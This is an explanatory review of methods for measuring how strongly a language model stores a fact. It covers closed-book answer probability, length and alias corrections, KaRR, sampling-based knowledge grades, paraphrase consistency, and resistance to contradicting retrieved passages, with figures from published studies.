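# Closed-Book Confidence, Paraphrase Consistency and Resistance to Contradiction as Measures of How Strongly a Language Model Stores a Fact

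## What it means for a fact to be stored strongly in a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The network is trained on enormous amounts of text, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts through this same process. If many training documents mention that the capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana, the adjustments make "Ljubljana" a likely continuation of "The capital of Slovenia is", and the model can answer the question without looking it up.

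Researchers call this parametric knowledge. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines it as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights; the working test is whether the model can state the fact when no passage in the prompt supplies it. Since an answer may run over several tokens, its probability is a product:

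P(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the model's tokenizer splits "Ljubljana" into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of, say, 0.90 and 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.89.

A closed-book prompt asks the question without any supporting text. An open-book prompt includes a passage, often one that a search component has just fetched, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the passage wrongly names Maribor as the capital of Slovenia, the probability of "Ljubljana" might fall from 0.89 to 0.30 while that of "Maribor" rises from 0.02 to 0.65 (these numbers are also invented). The passage changes the probabilities without changing the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking the same questions in three settings (weights alone, offline retrieval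 and online retrieval), so that gains from better access to information are not mistaken for improvements in the model.

Researchers cannot directly measure how strongly a model's weights store a fact, so they infer it from the model's behaviour. They look at the probability the model gives the answer in a closed-book prompt, whether it gives the same answer when the question is rephrased, and whether it keeps its answer when a passage contradicts it. It helps to define what "stored strongly" means before judging these measures, but the definition is not obvious.

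### Four senses of "strongly stored"

In one sense, a fact is stored strongly if the model saw it often during training. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) counts how often a country and its capital occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the open text collection used to train OLMo-7B. Slovakia and Bratislava, a fair comparison for the Slovenian pair, co-occur 613,776 times, while Aruba and Oranjestad co-occur 44,341 times and China and Beijing about 28 million times. These counts describe the corpus and don't show what the weights retained from it.

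"Strongly stored" can also mean that a model can recall the fact from many different prompts. For example, it might answer "Ljubljana" when asked "What is the capital of Slovenia?" or when completing an encyclopaedia sentence, and "Slovenia" when asked the reverse question, "Ljubljana is the capital of which country?" *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between encoded and known facts. A fact counted as encoded if the model got it right more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that reproduce the article's text up to the answer. It counted as known only if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Some of that gap follows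 from the definitions, since passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. The pattern of failures is more informative, because changing the phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 tests, whereas reversing the question lowered GPT-5's recall of encoded facts from 82.9% to 74%.

In the third sense, a fact is stored strongly if the model still gives it when the prompt includes a passage that contradicts it. This sense is the closest to the everyday idea of a firm belief. Augenstein reports experiments from 2024 in which her group showed models altered passages about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. The passages most easily overrode the facts that never change, although one would expect those to be the most resistant. A fact's changeability was a more consistent predictor of the outcome than its popularity.

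Finally, a fact may be hard to remove, which can be tested in two ways. The first is to drop documents from the training data, train the model again, and see whether it still answers "Ljubljana". With hundreds of thousands of co-occurrences, losing any hundred documents would presumably change very little, so the fact would be secure even though no single document mattered much to it. Retraining a large model for every such question costs too much, so researchers use influence estimates, which approximate how the answer would have changed. The second way is to leave the original data alone and train the finished model further to push the fact out, which is the usual form of "machine unlearning". Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones. Where the model got the fact seems to matter too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared facts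 from pretraining with facts added later by fine-tuning in two models that handle images and text. Under unlearning, the later additions collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained facts decayed much more slowly.

### Why the four come apart

These four do not all measure the same quantity. On average, models store more frequent facts more strongly, but there are many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge from pretraining data into a model, tracked which facts a model gained and lost over stretches of 20,000 training steps. Of the facts whose subject and answer co-occurred more than 1,000 times in a stretch, the model lost 5.2%, while it gained 8% of those with one to ten co-occurrences.

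A model can also hold some trace of a rare fact without giving it in its answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models, whose training corpus is public, with multiple-choice questions about things that occur in that corpus. For rare facts, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations reached 84% accuracy, against 54% for the models' own answers. Calderon and colleagues found much the same pattern without reading activations. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones, but direct recall of the encoded facts was 84.6% for popular pages and 63.3% for unpopular ones. Rare facts therefore look almost as strong as popular ones when judged by encoding, but a good deal weaker when judged by recall.

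Removal can separate from reachability as well. In a controlled experiment, Krishnan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the rest. They then used further training to suppress the answers to questions about where these people worked. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for frequent and rare people alike. When the researchers instead let the smallest model complete a biography sentence, it still supplied the employer about 20 points more often for the frequent group. Someone who only asked questions would have concluded that both groups were equally gone. (A third method, training the model to reply "I don't know", left sentence completion almost untouched in both groups.)

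Recall and resistance may be the most weakly linked of these measures. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, could produce the original value without any passage for 220 of the claims tested, but it repeated the false value on 191 of those. Recall made some difference, since the model kept its own answer on 13.2% of the claims it could produce unaided and 2.9% of the rest, but the outcome depended mostly on other factors. A plausible reason is that the prompt asks for an answer based on the documents, so a model that follows instructions well will repeat a false "Maribor" from the documents however strongly its weights store "Ljubljana".

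### Why a graded score is wanted

The same experiments suggest that the labels "memorised" and "retrieved" are too coarse. Across six models, Abbas and colleagues classed between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims as coming from memory, because the model repeated the original value after the edit. The share depended heavily on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years, although the model's weights were the same throughout. Most likely, memory and the passage both influence the answer, and a less believable passage has less influence. The label shows only which influence was stronger for one size of edit. Some answers fit neither label. In about a quarter of its records, the larger Qwen2.5-14B reported the passage's value, gave its own and objected that the source looked wrong.

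A continuous score could measure how strongly a model's memory favored an answer before the model saw the retrieved passage, which anyone auditing the origin of an answer needs to know. Citations don't provide this information. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how a model can already have the answer and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but the model did not get the answer from it. Training for correct answers does not seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared two search agents, trained by reinforcement learning, with the models they started from. Across four datasets, the rate of these after-the-fact citations changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of the changes were distinguishable from zero.

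So the auditor has to ask the question again without the passage. Abbas and colleagues tested whether the auditor could instead read the model's confidence with the passage still in place. On five of six models, the probability of the disputed value in that condition separated remembered claims from passage-based ones no better than chance. The useful signal was the distribution before the passage was added and how far the passage then shifted it. They explain that a remembered claim and a copied one look alike once a supporting passage is in the prompt. Even the no-passage test measures only what the model could have said by itself, which, as the 191 claims show, is not necessarily what it relied on.

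### A closed-book audit in current use

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) examines what happens inside a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, when it chooses between two supplied documents that give incompatible answers to the same question. If the weights already favour one answer, the choice may depend little on either document. To control for this, Assefa and Cho used a simple closed-book test. They put each question to the model without the documents and compared its reply with lists of accepted names for the two answers.

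| Closed-book result | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer recovered ("unknown") | 1,131 | 81.6% |
| Correct answer | 175 | 12.6% |
| Ambiguous | 46 | 3.3% |
| The misleading document's answer | 34 | 2.5% |
| Total | 1,386 | 100% |

Assefa and Cho could then repeat key analyses on the "unknown" rows, where memory is least likely to interfere. They rightly call the sorting "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge". If a model gave "Maribor" a probability of 0.35 and "Ljubljana" 0.30 (invented figures), a procedure that keeps only the most probable answer would miss "Ljubljana". Matching answers against a list of accepted strings also misses some correct ones. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that names "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch and is marked wrong because the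 reference answer is "Tuckahoe marble". Restricting the output to valid names from a knowledge base raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on one question set by 7.4 points. A rough filter is probably good enough for Assefa and Cho's purpose, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the model holds nothing about 1,131 facts.

### When to believe a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one we can't measure directly. Psychologists use proxies for intelligence and anxiety, and they have more confidence in a proxy if it agrees with other proxies for the same thing, which they call convergent validity. The same test applies to language models. If a model gives a higher closed-book probability to Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia than to Oranjestad as the capital of Aruba, its answer about Slovenia should also be more stable when the question is rephrased. But agreement is weak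 evidence when two measures draw on the same source. For example, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will also repeat that answer nearly every time we sample the same prompt, so high scores on both measures are close to a single piece of evidence.

These measures therefore need to be checked against something established without asking the model. Training data can serve this purpose when the corpus is open. Ye and colleagues compared questions on material in OLMo 2's corpus with questions on events after the model's release, and measured how often repeated samples chose the same option. (This is sampling consistency, which involves no rewording of the question.) The 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.7% and 89.7% on two sets of seen material and about 79% on two sets of unseen material, so consistency was higher on seen material, as expected if it tracks storage.

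It also illustrates the remaining requirement, that a proxy should not change when something unrelated to storage varies. A consistency of 79% on events the model could not have read about must come from something other than a stored fact, perhaps a settled habit of guessing among a few options. Differences between models can also affect a proxy. On a normalised probability score from the same experiments, the 13-billion-parameter model reached just under 30 on material it had seen, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached just over 30 on material it had not. The score separates seen from unseen material within each model, but a score of 30 cannot be interpreted without knowing which model produced it.

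## Answer probability without a supporting passage

A researcher can calculate an answer's probability from a single run of the model by adding the answer after a closed-book prompt and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, its probability is 0.54. If the model answered the same prompt many times, sampling each token according to the probabilities it assigns, about 54% of the replies would start with that answer.

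Most software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product for a long answer can be too small for a computer to store accurately:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

For token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the natural logs sum to −0.62. This sum is the log of the answer's probability, so it ranks answers in the same order as the probability does and has the same flaws as a measure.

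The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt as well as the fact. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, so researchers usually put a few solved examples first to show the format. The labels that mark the question and answer also affect the probability. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, gave a model trained only on Spanish text the same questions with English labels ("Question", "Answer") and with Spanish ones. The Spanish labels raised the log-probability of the first answer token by a median of 1.03 for correct answers, which nearly triples the probability, but barely changed the log-probabilities of later tokens.

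### Correcting for length

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long names tend to score lower than short ones. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

normalised score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the geometric mean is √0.54, or about 0.73. This removes the penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability that the model gives the answer. In another invented example, one answer is a single token with probability 0.50, and its rival is two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.99. The model would give the first answer in half of its replies and the rival in about 30%, yet the rival has the higher normalised score, 0.54 against 0.50. This often happens with names. Once a model has produced "Ljub", the rest of the name is nearly certain, and the high probability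 of the second token raises the score even though the first token largely determined the answer.

Whether normalising helps depends on the task. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports results for GPT-3, now dated, in which it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For short factual answers, the plain product is probably the better default, since it at least corresponds to how often the model would give the answer.

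### Adding up the names of one answer

Asked for the most populous country in North America, a model might give "United States" a probability of 0.35, "USA" 0.19 and "Canada" 0.40 (invented figures). Compared string by string, Canada comes first, although the model would name the right country 54% of the time. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They describe GPT-3 preferring "USA" to "Canada" but "Canada" to "U.S. of A.". The remedy is to add the names together:

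P(answer) = P(name 1) + P(name 2) + …

The probability of "United States" already includes every reply that continues to "United States of America", so adding the probability of the longer name counts those replies twice. Scoring each name together with an end-of-answer token, such as a line break, avoids this. The sum is still a lower bound on the answer's probability, because no list of names is complete.

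The 2026 study by Janeiro and colleagues shows how much wording can matter. They trained English and Spanish models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same documents, in the original and in translation, so any large difference in scores should come from the test and not from what the models had read. They then had another model write about five alternative wordings of every option in several multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method, ParaEval, gives each option the score of its most probable wording. These are the log-probabilities for one ARC-Easy question:

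| Option | Benchmark's wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|
| parasite-host (correct) | −4.2 | −0.5 ("parasitism") |
| mutualism | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| commensalism | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| predator-prey | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Changing "parasite-host" to "parasitism" raises the probability of the correct option from about 1.5% to 61%. In a more extreme case, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" had a log probability of −28.9 and "Streak test" had −10.6, which makes the shorter wording nearly 90 million times more probable. Much of that difference must come from length, but length does not explain the overall pattern, since ParaEval selected the shortest option in 33.8% of the English questions, exactly as often as ordinary scoring did.

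For the 1-billion-parameter English model, rewording only the correct answers raised ARC-Easy accuracy from 72.3% to 79.9%, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12 points. Neither test is fair, because the reworded side has several wordings and the other has one. When every option was reworded, accuracy fell only slightly, to 70.4%, but 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. These 251 reversals matter more than the average when scoring individual facts.

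ParaEval also cut the gap between the English and Spanish models from 2.30 points to 0.28 on ARC-Easy, and from 2.68 to 0.49 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This is a correction only if the two models know the same things. That is plausible, but translation can lose content, and on TriviaQA, where the models write their own answers, the English model stayed 4.36 points ahead even after the researchers accepted more wordings. A cleaner control compared two English models, one trained on the original text and the other on text translated into Spanish and back. The gap between them on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1.

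In the same ARC-Easy comparison, adding up the probabilities of all the wordings gave a similar result to taking the best one, leaving a gap of 0.58 points. Averaging the log-probabilities left a gap of 4.84 points, presumably because every awkward wording on the list lowers an answer's average. Wording also affects larger models. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, rewording only the correct answers raised Llama-3.1-70B's English score from 66.2% to 72.4%.

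### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A probability of 0.30 means one thing if the next-best answer has 0.02 and another if it has 0.29. The margin records the difference:

margin = log P(answer) − log P(best rival)

In the table, the correct answer has a margin of −0.6 in the benchmark's wording and +3.1 in the best wording. A margin cancels any shift shared by all the options. For example, the Spanish labels raised the first token of wrong answers by a median of 0.89 and that of correct answers by 1.03, so subtraction would remove most of the effect. The margin does not cancel wording effects on only one option, and it depends on which rival answers the researcher included.

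Rank is a coarser measure, equal to one plus the number of candidates that score higher, so "parasite-host" is joint second in its original wording and "parasitism" is first. Ranks allow rough comparisons between models whose probabilities are on different scales, but an answer ranks first whether it leads by a little or a lot.

A lenient rank cutoff can also count a fact as known because the answer is a common one. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. They made false facts by replacing the right answer with one the model tends to give to that kind of question regardless of the subject. A rule that counts a fact as known when the answer is among the model's top ten outputs accepted 64% of the false facts and only about 17% of the true ones, a figure obtained by subtraction from their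 reported gap. A rule that requires the answer to be the top output accepted about 4% of each, so neither rule separated what the model knew about the subject from the answers it gives for any subject.

### Allowing for answers that are likely anyway

The obvious correction is to divide by how probable the answer is without the question. Holtzman and colleagues did this with a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", in place of the full question:

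corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, so, like length normalisation, it does not help on every task.

Dong and colleagues built a version specifically for facts, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, for example Shakespeare, occupation, playwright. One ratio compares the answer's probability with its probability when the prompt names the subject but leaves the relation open. The other leaves the subject open and keeps the relation. KaRR is their geometric mean:

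KaRR = √[ P(a | s, r) / P(a | s) × P(a | s, r) / P(a | r) ]

Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 after a prompt about Shakespeare's occupation, 0.02 after prompts that mention Shakespeare with no particular relation, and 0.01 after prompts about people's occupations in general. The ratios are 15 and 30, and KaRR is about 21. If the corresponding probabilities of "actor" for a film star are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20, the ratios are 6 and 3, and KaRR is only about 4, though the model is twice as likely to give the right answer.

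That is the intended effect, since "actor" would be a good guess for many people. But the formula also limits how high such facts can score. Even if the model gave "actor" a probability of 1, KaRR could not exceed about 7 here. Dong and colleagues counted a fact as known above 22, a threshold they chose to match human judgements of GPT-2 XL. By that rule, no amount of training on the film star would make the fact count as known unless the two baseline probabilities also fell. KaRR is therefore better at measuring how much the subject and relation raise an answer's probability than how strongly the model stores a common answer.

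KaRR did better than the simpler scores in the paper's tests. It accepted 1.9% of the false facts and about 17% of the true ones. For 410 facts, three people wrote prompts to probe GPT-2 XL and three others rated its replies. KaRR's ranking of the facts agreed with the human ranking at a Kendall's τ of 0.43 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order), against 0.32 for the average probability over several prompts and 0.17 for the top-output rule. The paper calls 0.43 strong, but "moderate" seems fairer, since with no ties the two rankings would order only about 72% of pairs the same way. KaRR also sums over aliases of the subject and answer and over several phrasings of the relation. This reduces the effect of a lucky prompt, but any later agreement between KaRR and paraphrase consistency would partly result from how KaRR is calculated.

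### Sampling answers and asking the model to rate them

All the scores so far need token probabilities. A researcher can instead let the model answer n times and count:

share correct = number of correct answers / n

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probability distribution over the next token before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, while at 0 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). At temperature 1, the share of sampled answers that are correct estimates the total probability of all the answers the checker accepts, so researchers don't have to list those answers in advance and score each one.

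The remaining error comes from sampling and from the checker's mistakes. If the true probability is 0.54, an estimate from thirty samples has a standard error of about 0.09. Questions with many right answers can also inflate the score. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random from that range would be right about three times in four.

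They also gave models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label for "true". Because the model outputs only a label, the length and rarity of the answer's wording don't directly affect this probability. But P(True) tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing it, and models rated their own answers less reliably than answers from elsewhere. Without solved examples in the prompt, the ratings were poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Including twenty examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the question helped it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

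### From samples to grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used repeated sampling to sort questions into four grades. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten prompts that differed in their solved examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. The last column below shows how the model did on separate test questions of each grade after fine-tuning on a natural mix of the grades.

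| Grade | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer correct with all ten prompts | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer correct with some prompts | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never correct, but some sample is | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% | 1.8% |

The accuracies are good evidence that the grades capture something lasting, because the grades predict the model's answers even after fine-tuning has changed its weights. The grades also seem to identify unknown questions better than P(True) does. When Gekhman and colleagues used low P(True) for the reference answer to mark a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered far more of them correctly than it did the questions graded unknown. They call that comparison preliminary, and the study covers only one model.

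The ten prompts keep the question's wording fixed, so a grade of "highly known" does not imply that the model would give the same answer to a paraphrased question. Sampling at temperature 0.5 also makes unlikely answers even less likely to appear. For example, if a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 (invented figures), sampling at 0.5 reduces the smaller probability to about 0.012. A fact can therefore be graded "unknown" even though the model gives the correct answer a noticeable probability.

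Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, added confidence as a second dimension. They took one greedy answer and six sampled answers for each of 3,000 questions. If any answer is right, the fact is graded highly, maybe or weakly known. If all are wrong, the grade depends on how much the wrong answers agree. For example, if a model always names Saturn as the largest planet, the fact is a "confident unknown", but if its answers vary between Saturn, Mars and Venus, the fact is an "unconfident unknown". The labels do not match the earlier scheme exactly. "Maybe known" here can mean that the greedy answer is right but the samples vary, whereas Gekhman and colleagues use it for greedy answers that change with the prompt.

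The extra grades distinguish a model that consistently gives a wrong answer from one that has no consistent answer, which accuracy alone cannot do. Models with higher accuracy had more highly known facts but also more confident unknowns. Fang and Tang combine the grades into one score, with weights from 6 for highly known down to 1 for confident unknown. The order of the lowest grades reflects which failure is worse for a user, which makes it odd as a measure of storage. A model that always says "Saturn" scores lower than one that guesses at random, though neither has shown any sign of storing "Jupiter".

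### Tuned models and interfaces that return only text

Most people use models further trained to follow instructions, and this training changes the probabilities. In early work, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model tuned with human feedback looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three tests. In an invented example with two labels at 0.99 and 0.01, that adjustment gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Taking the 0.99 at face value would make the fact seem much more secure than the adjusted figure suggests.

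Tuning can raise or lower a model's score. In 2023, Dong and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with two models tuned from it. The share of facts above their KaRR threshold was 13.9% for LLaMA, 8.2% for Alpaca and 19.5% for Vicuna. More recently, Fang and Tang tested five open-weight models on closed-book questions and found that instruction tuning generally lowered both accuracy and their combined score. Asking the tuned models to reason step by step raised the scores again. This suggests that some of the loss was in how the models expressed facts, because a prompt can't restore facts that the weights no longer store.

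The results of Janeiro and colleagues give weaker support for the same conclusion. Of the four large open-weight models they tested, only GPT-OSS 120B was instruction-tuned. It had the lowest English score on ARC-Challenge, 57.4% against 65.8–66.5% for the others, and the widest gap between English and Spanish, 12.2 points against 4.0–7.3. Scoring bare answer strings may work less well for a model trained to reply in a conversation. This is only a guess, because there was just one tuned model and it differs from the others in many ways.

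When a commercial interface returns text without token probabilities, exact answer probabilities, margins and KaRR cannot be calculated, a limitation that Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Sampling still works, and Fang and Tang used it to grade GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but small samples are imprecise for both low and high probabilities. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.1, six samples at temperature 1 will miss it 53% of the time. Thirty correct answers out of thirty are compatible with any probability above about 0.90, so a sample of that size cannot distinguish a fairly secure fact from a very secure one. Fang and Tang also sampled some models at temperature 0.5 and others at 1, which makes the confidence grades harder to compare between models.

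Closed-book probability is harder to measure in models that reason before answering, because the probability of "Ljubljana" then depends on the reasoning, which may already contain the word. A researcher has to average over many reasoning traces, in practice by sampling complete replies and finding the fraction that are correct.

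## Consistency of the answer across rephrasings

A model that stores a fact, rather than just one sentence that states it, should give the same answer when the question is reworded. Paraphrase consistency measures how often it does.

### Agreement between pairs of rephrasings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations. Two of the patterns for a television network are "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y". The researchers fill in a subject, hide the object and let the model supply it, so "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should get the same answer. A relation with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, and the score is the share of pairs on which the answers match:

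consistency = matching pairs / [n(n − 1)/2]

In an invented example, four of five patterns return "Showtime" and the fifth returns "HBO", so 6 of the 10 pairs match and the score is 60%. One differing answer would give a score of 78% with nine patterns and 90% with twenty. ParaRel has between 2 and 20 patterns per relation, so scores for single facts from different relations are hard to compare. Averages over many facts are easier to compare because the expected share of matching pairs does not depend on the number of patterns.

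Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in blanks instead of continuing text. They made the task easier by letting each model choose only among objects that occur with the relation, and they scored consistency on the 31 relations that allow a single answer. BERT-large did best, with an average consistency of 61.1%, but its score ranged from 44% for ownership to 92% for capitals. It got 48.1% of the facts right using one standard pattern per relation, 65.7% right on at least one pattern, and 29.5% right on all of them.

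BERT-large was also more consistent on the facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%). More varied answers have more chances to include the right one, which should lower consistency in the first group, so the gap is stronger evidence of a link between consistency and correctness than it may look. Still, the consistency score does not depend on correctness, and a rule that always names a relation's most common object scores 100%.

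### Wording effects in newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025. They used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling cannot explain the changes they saw. A grader labelled every answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives some of their results on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

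| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority of wordings | Original label differs from majority | At least two labels across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's label changes at least once in nearly a third of the question sets, but its accuracy barely changes because the gains and losses cancel out. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that phrasing had no significant effect on recall, since average recall can stay level even when the model recalls different facts under different phrasings.

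These figures aren't comparable to ParaRel's 61.1% because they measure agreement between labels. Two different wrong answers are both labeled "incorrect" and so count as agreement, while a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as disagreement. The labels also explain why LLaMA-3.1 8B looks so consistent. On a subset of the questions, it declined to answer 95% of the time in the original wording, and a model that nearly always declines will usually get the same label when a question is rephrased.

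Larger Qwen 3 models gave more stable answers than smaller ones, on average over four question sets, two of them mathematical. Letting the models reason at length before answering also made their answers more stable, although many still changed.

There is less evidence for the generation of models after these. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) reports highly consistent answers to 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in the original form and in five rephrased forms, though consistency varied with the phrasing. The study compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Two long answers can have similar embeddings and still disagree about a date, so the result is weak evidence about consistency on single facts.

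One correct answer among several wrong ones doesn't prove that a model holds the fact, because more wordings also give it more chances to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers would be right at least once in eight independent tries 90% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats a correct answer that fails under rewording roughly as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but can't maintain a stable response. Faghih and colleagues go further and use the share of questions with at least one correct answer as an approximate ceiling on what a model knows.

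They also tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Correct answers rose for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, which looks more like extra guessing than better recall.

### A score from seven paraphrases

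Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, wanted a "memory strength" for each question so that they could sort questions for an experiment with contradicting passages. They had GPT-3.5 write seven paraphrases and put each one to the model under test without any passage. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, then grouped the answers that agreed. If group i holds Nᵢ of the n answers, the score is:

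S = Σ (Nᵢ/n) log(Nᵢ/n)

This is the negative of the groups' entropy, so the highest possible score is 0. The paper writes "log" without giving a base, but its scale ends at −2, which fits natural logarithms. Seven different answers would score −1.95 with natural logarithms and −2.81 with base 2. If six answers agree and one differs, the score is (6/7) ln(6/7) + (1/7) ln(1/7) = −0.13 − 0.28 = −0.41. If five agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the score is −0.24 − 0.28 − 0.28 = −0.80.

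Li and colleagues sorted the questions by score into four groups: low (−2 to −1), mid-low (−1 to −0.5), mid-high (−0.5 to −0.25) and high (−0.25 to 0). Working out the possible scores shows what each group can contain. The third column gives ParaRel's measure for the same answers.

| How the seven answers split | S | Matching pairs | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 100% | High |
| 6, 1 | −0.41 | 71% | Mid-high |
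| 5, 2 | −0.60 | 52% | Mid-low |
| 4, 3 | −0.68 | 43% | Mid-low |
| 5, 1, 1 | −0.80 | 48% | Mid-low |
| 4, 2, 1 | −0.96 | 33% | Mid-low |
| 3, 3, 1 | −1.00 | 29% | Low |
| All different | −1.95 | 0% | Low |

Seven answers can split in only 15 ways, and no split scores between −0.41 and 0. The high group can therefore contain only questions whose seven answers all match, and the mid-high group only questions where one answer differs, so a single changed answer is enough to move a question from the high group to the mid-high group.

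The score's coarseness matters most at the top of its range. Most questions in Natural Questions, which covers fairly well-known subjects, fell in the top bin with the maximum score, so the measure could not rank them. A unanimous result is also weak evidence that the model will give the same answer to the next paraphrase. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives its usual answer to 90% of all possible rewordings. Seven independent rewordings would still give a score of 0 about 48% of the time and −0.41 about 37% of the time, so chance alone would put equally stable facts in different groups.

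The choice of formula can also change how facts rank for consistency. Seven answers split four and three are more stable than seven split five, one and one by entropy, but less stable by ParaRel's measure. The share of answers in the largest group is probably the easiest number to interpret when judging whether a model has one settled answer.

### Rewording a question and repeating it

Sampling consistency is measured by repeating one prompt, so it can be higher or lower than paraphrase consistency. Elazar and colleagues report an example involving Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman born in Amsterdam. BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a …-born person" with Luxembourg. Its top answer to a given pattern is always the same, so repeating any one pattern would show perfect agreement even though the three patterns gave three different answers.

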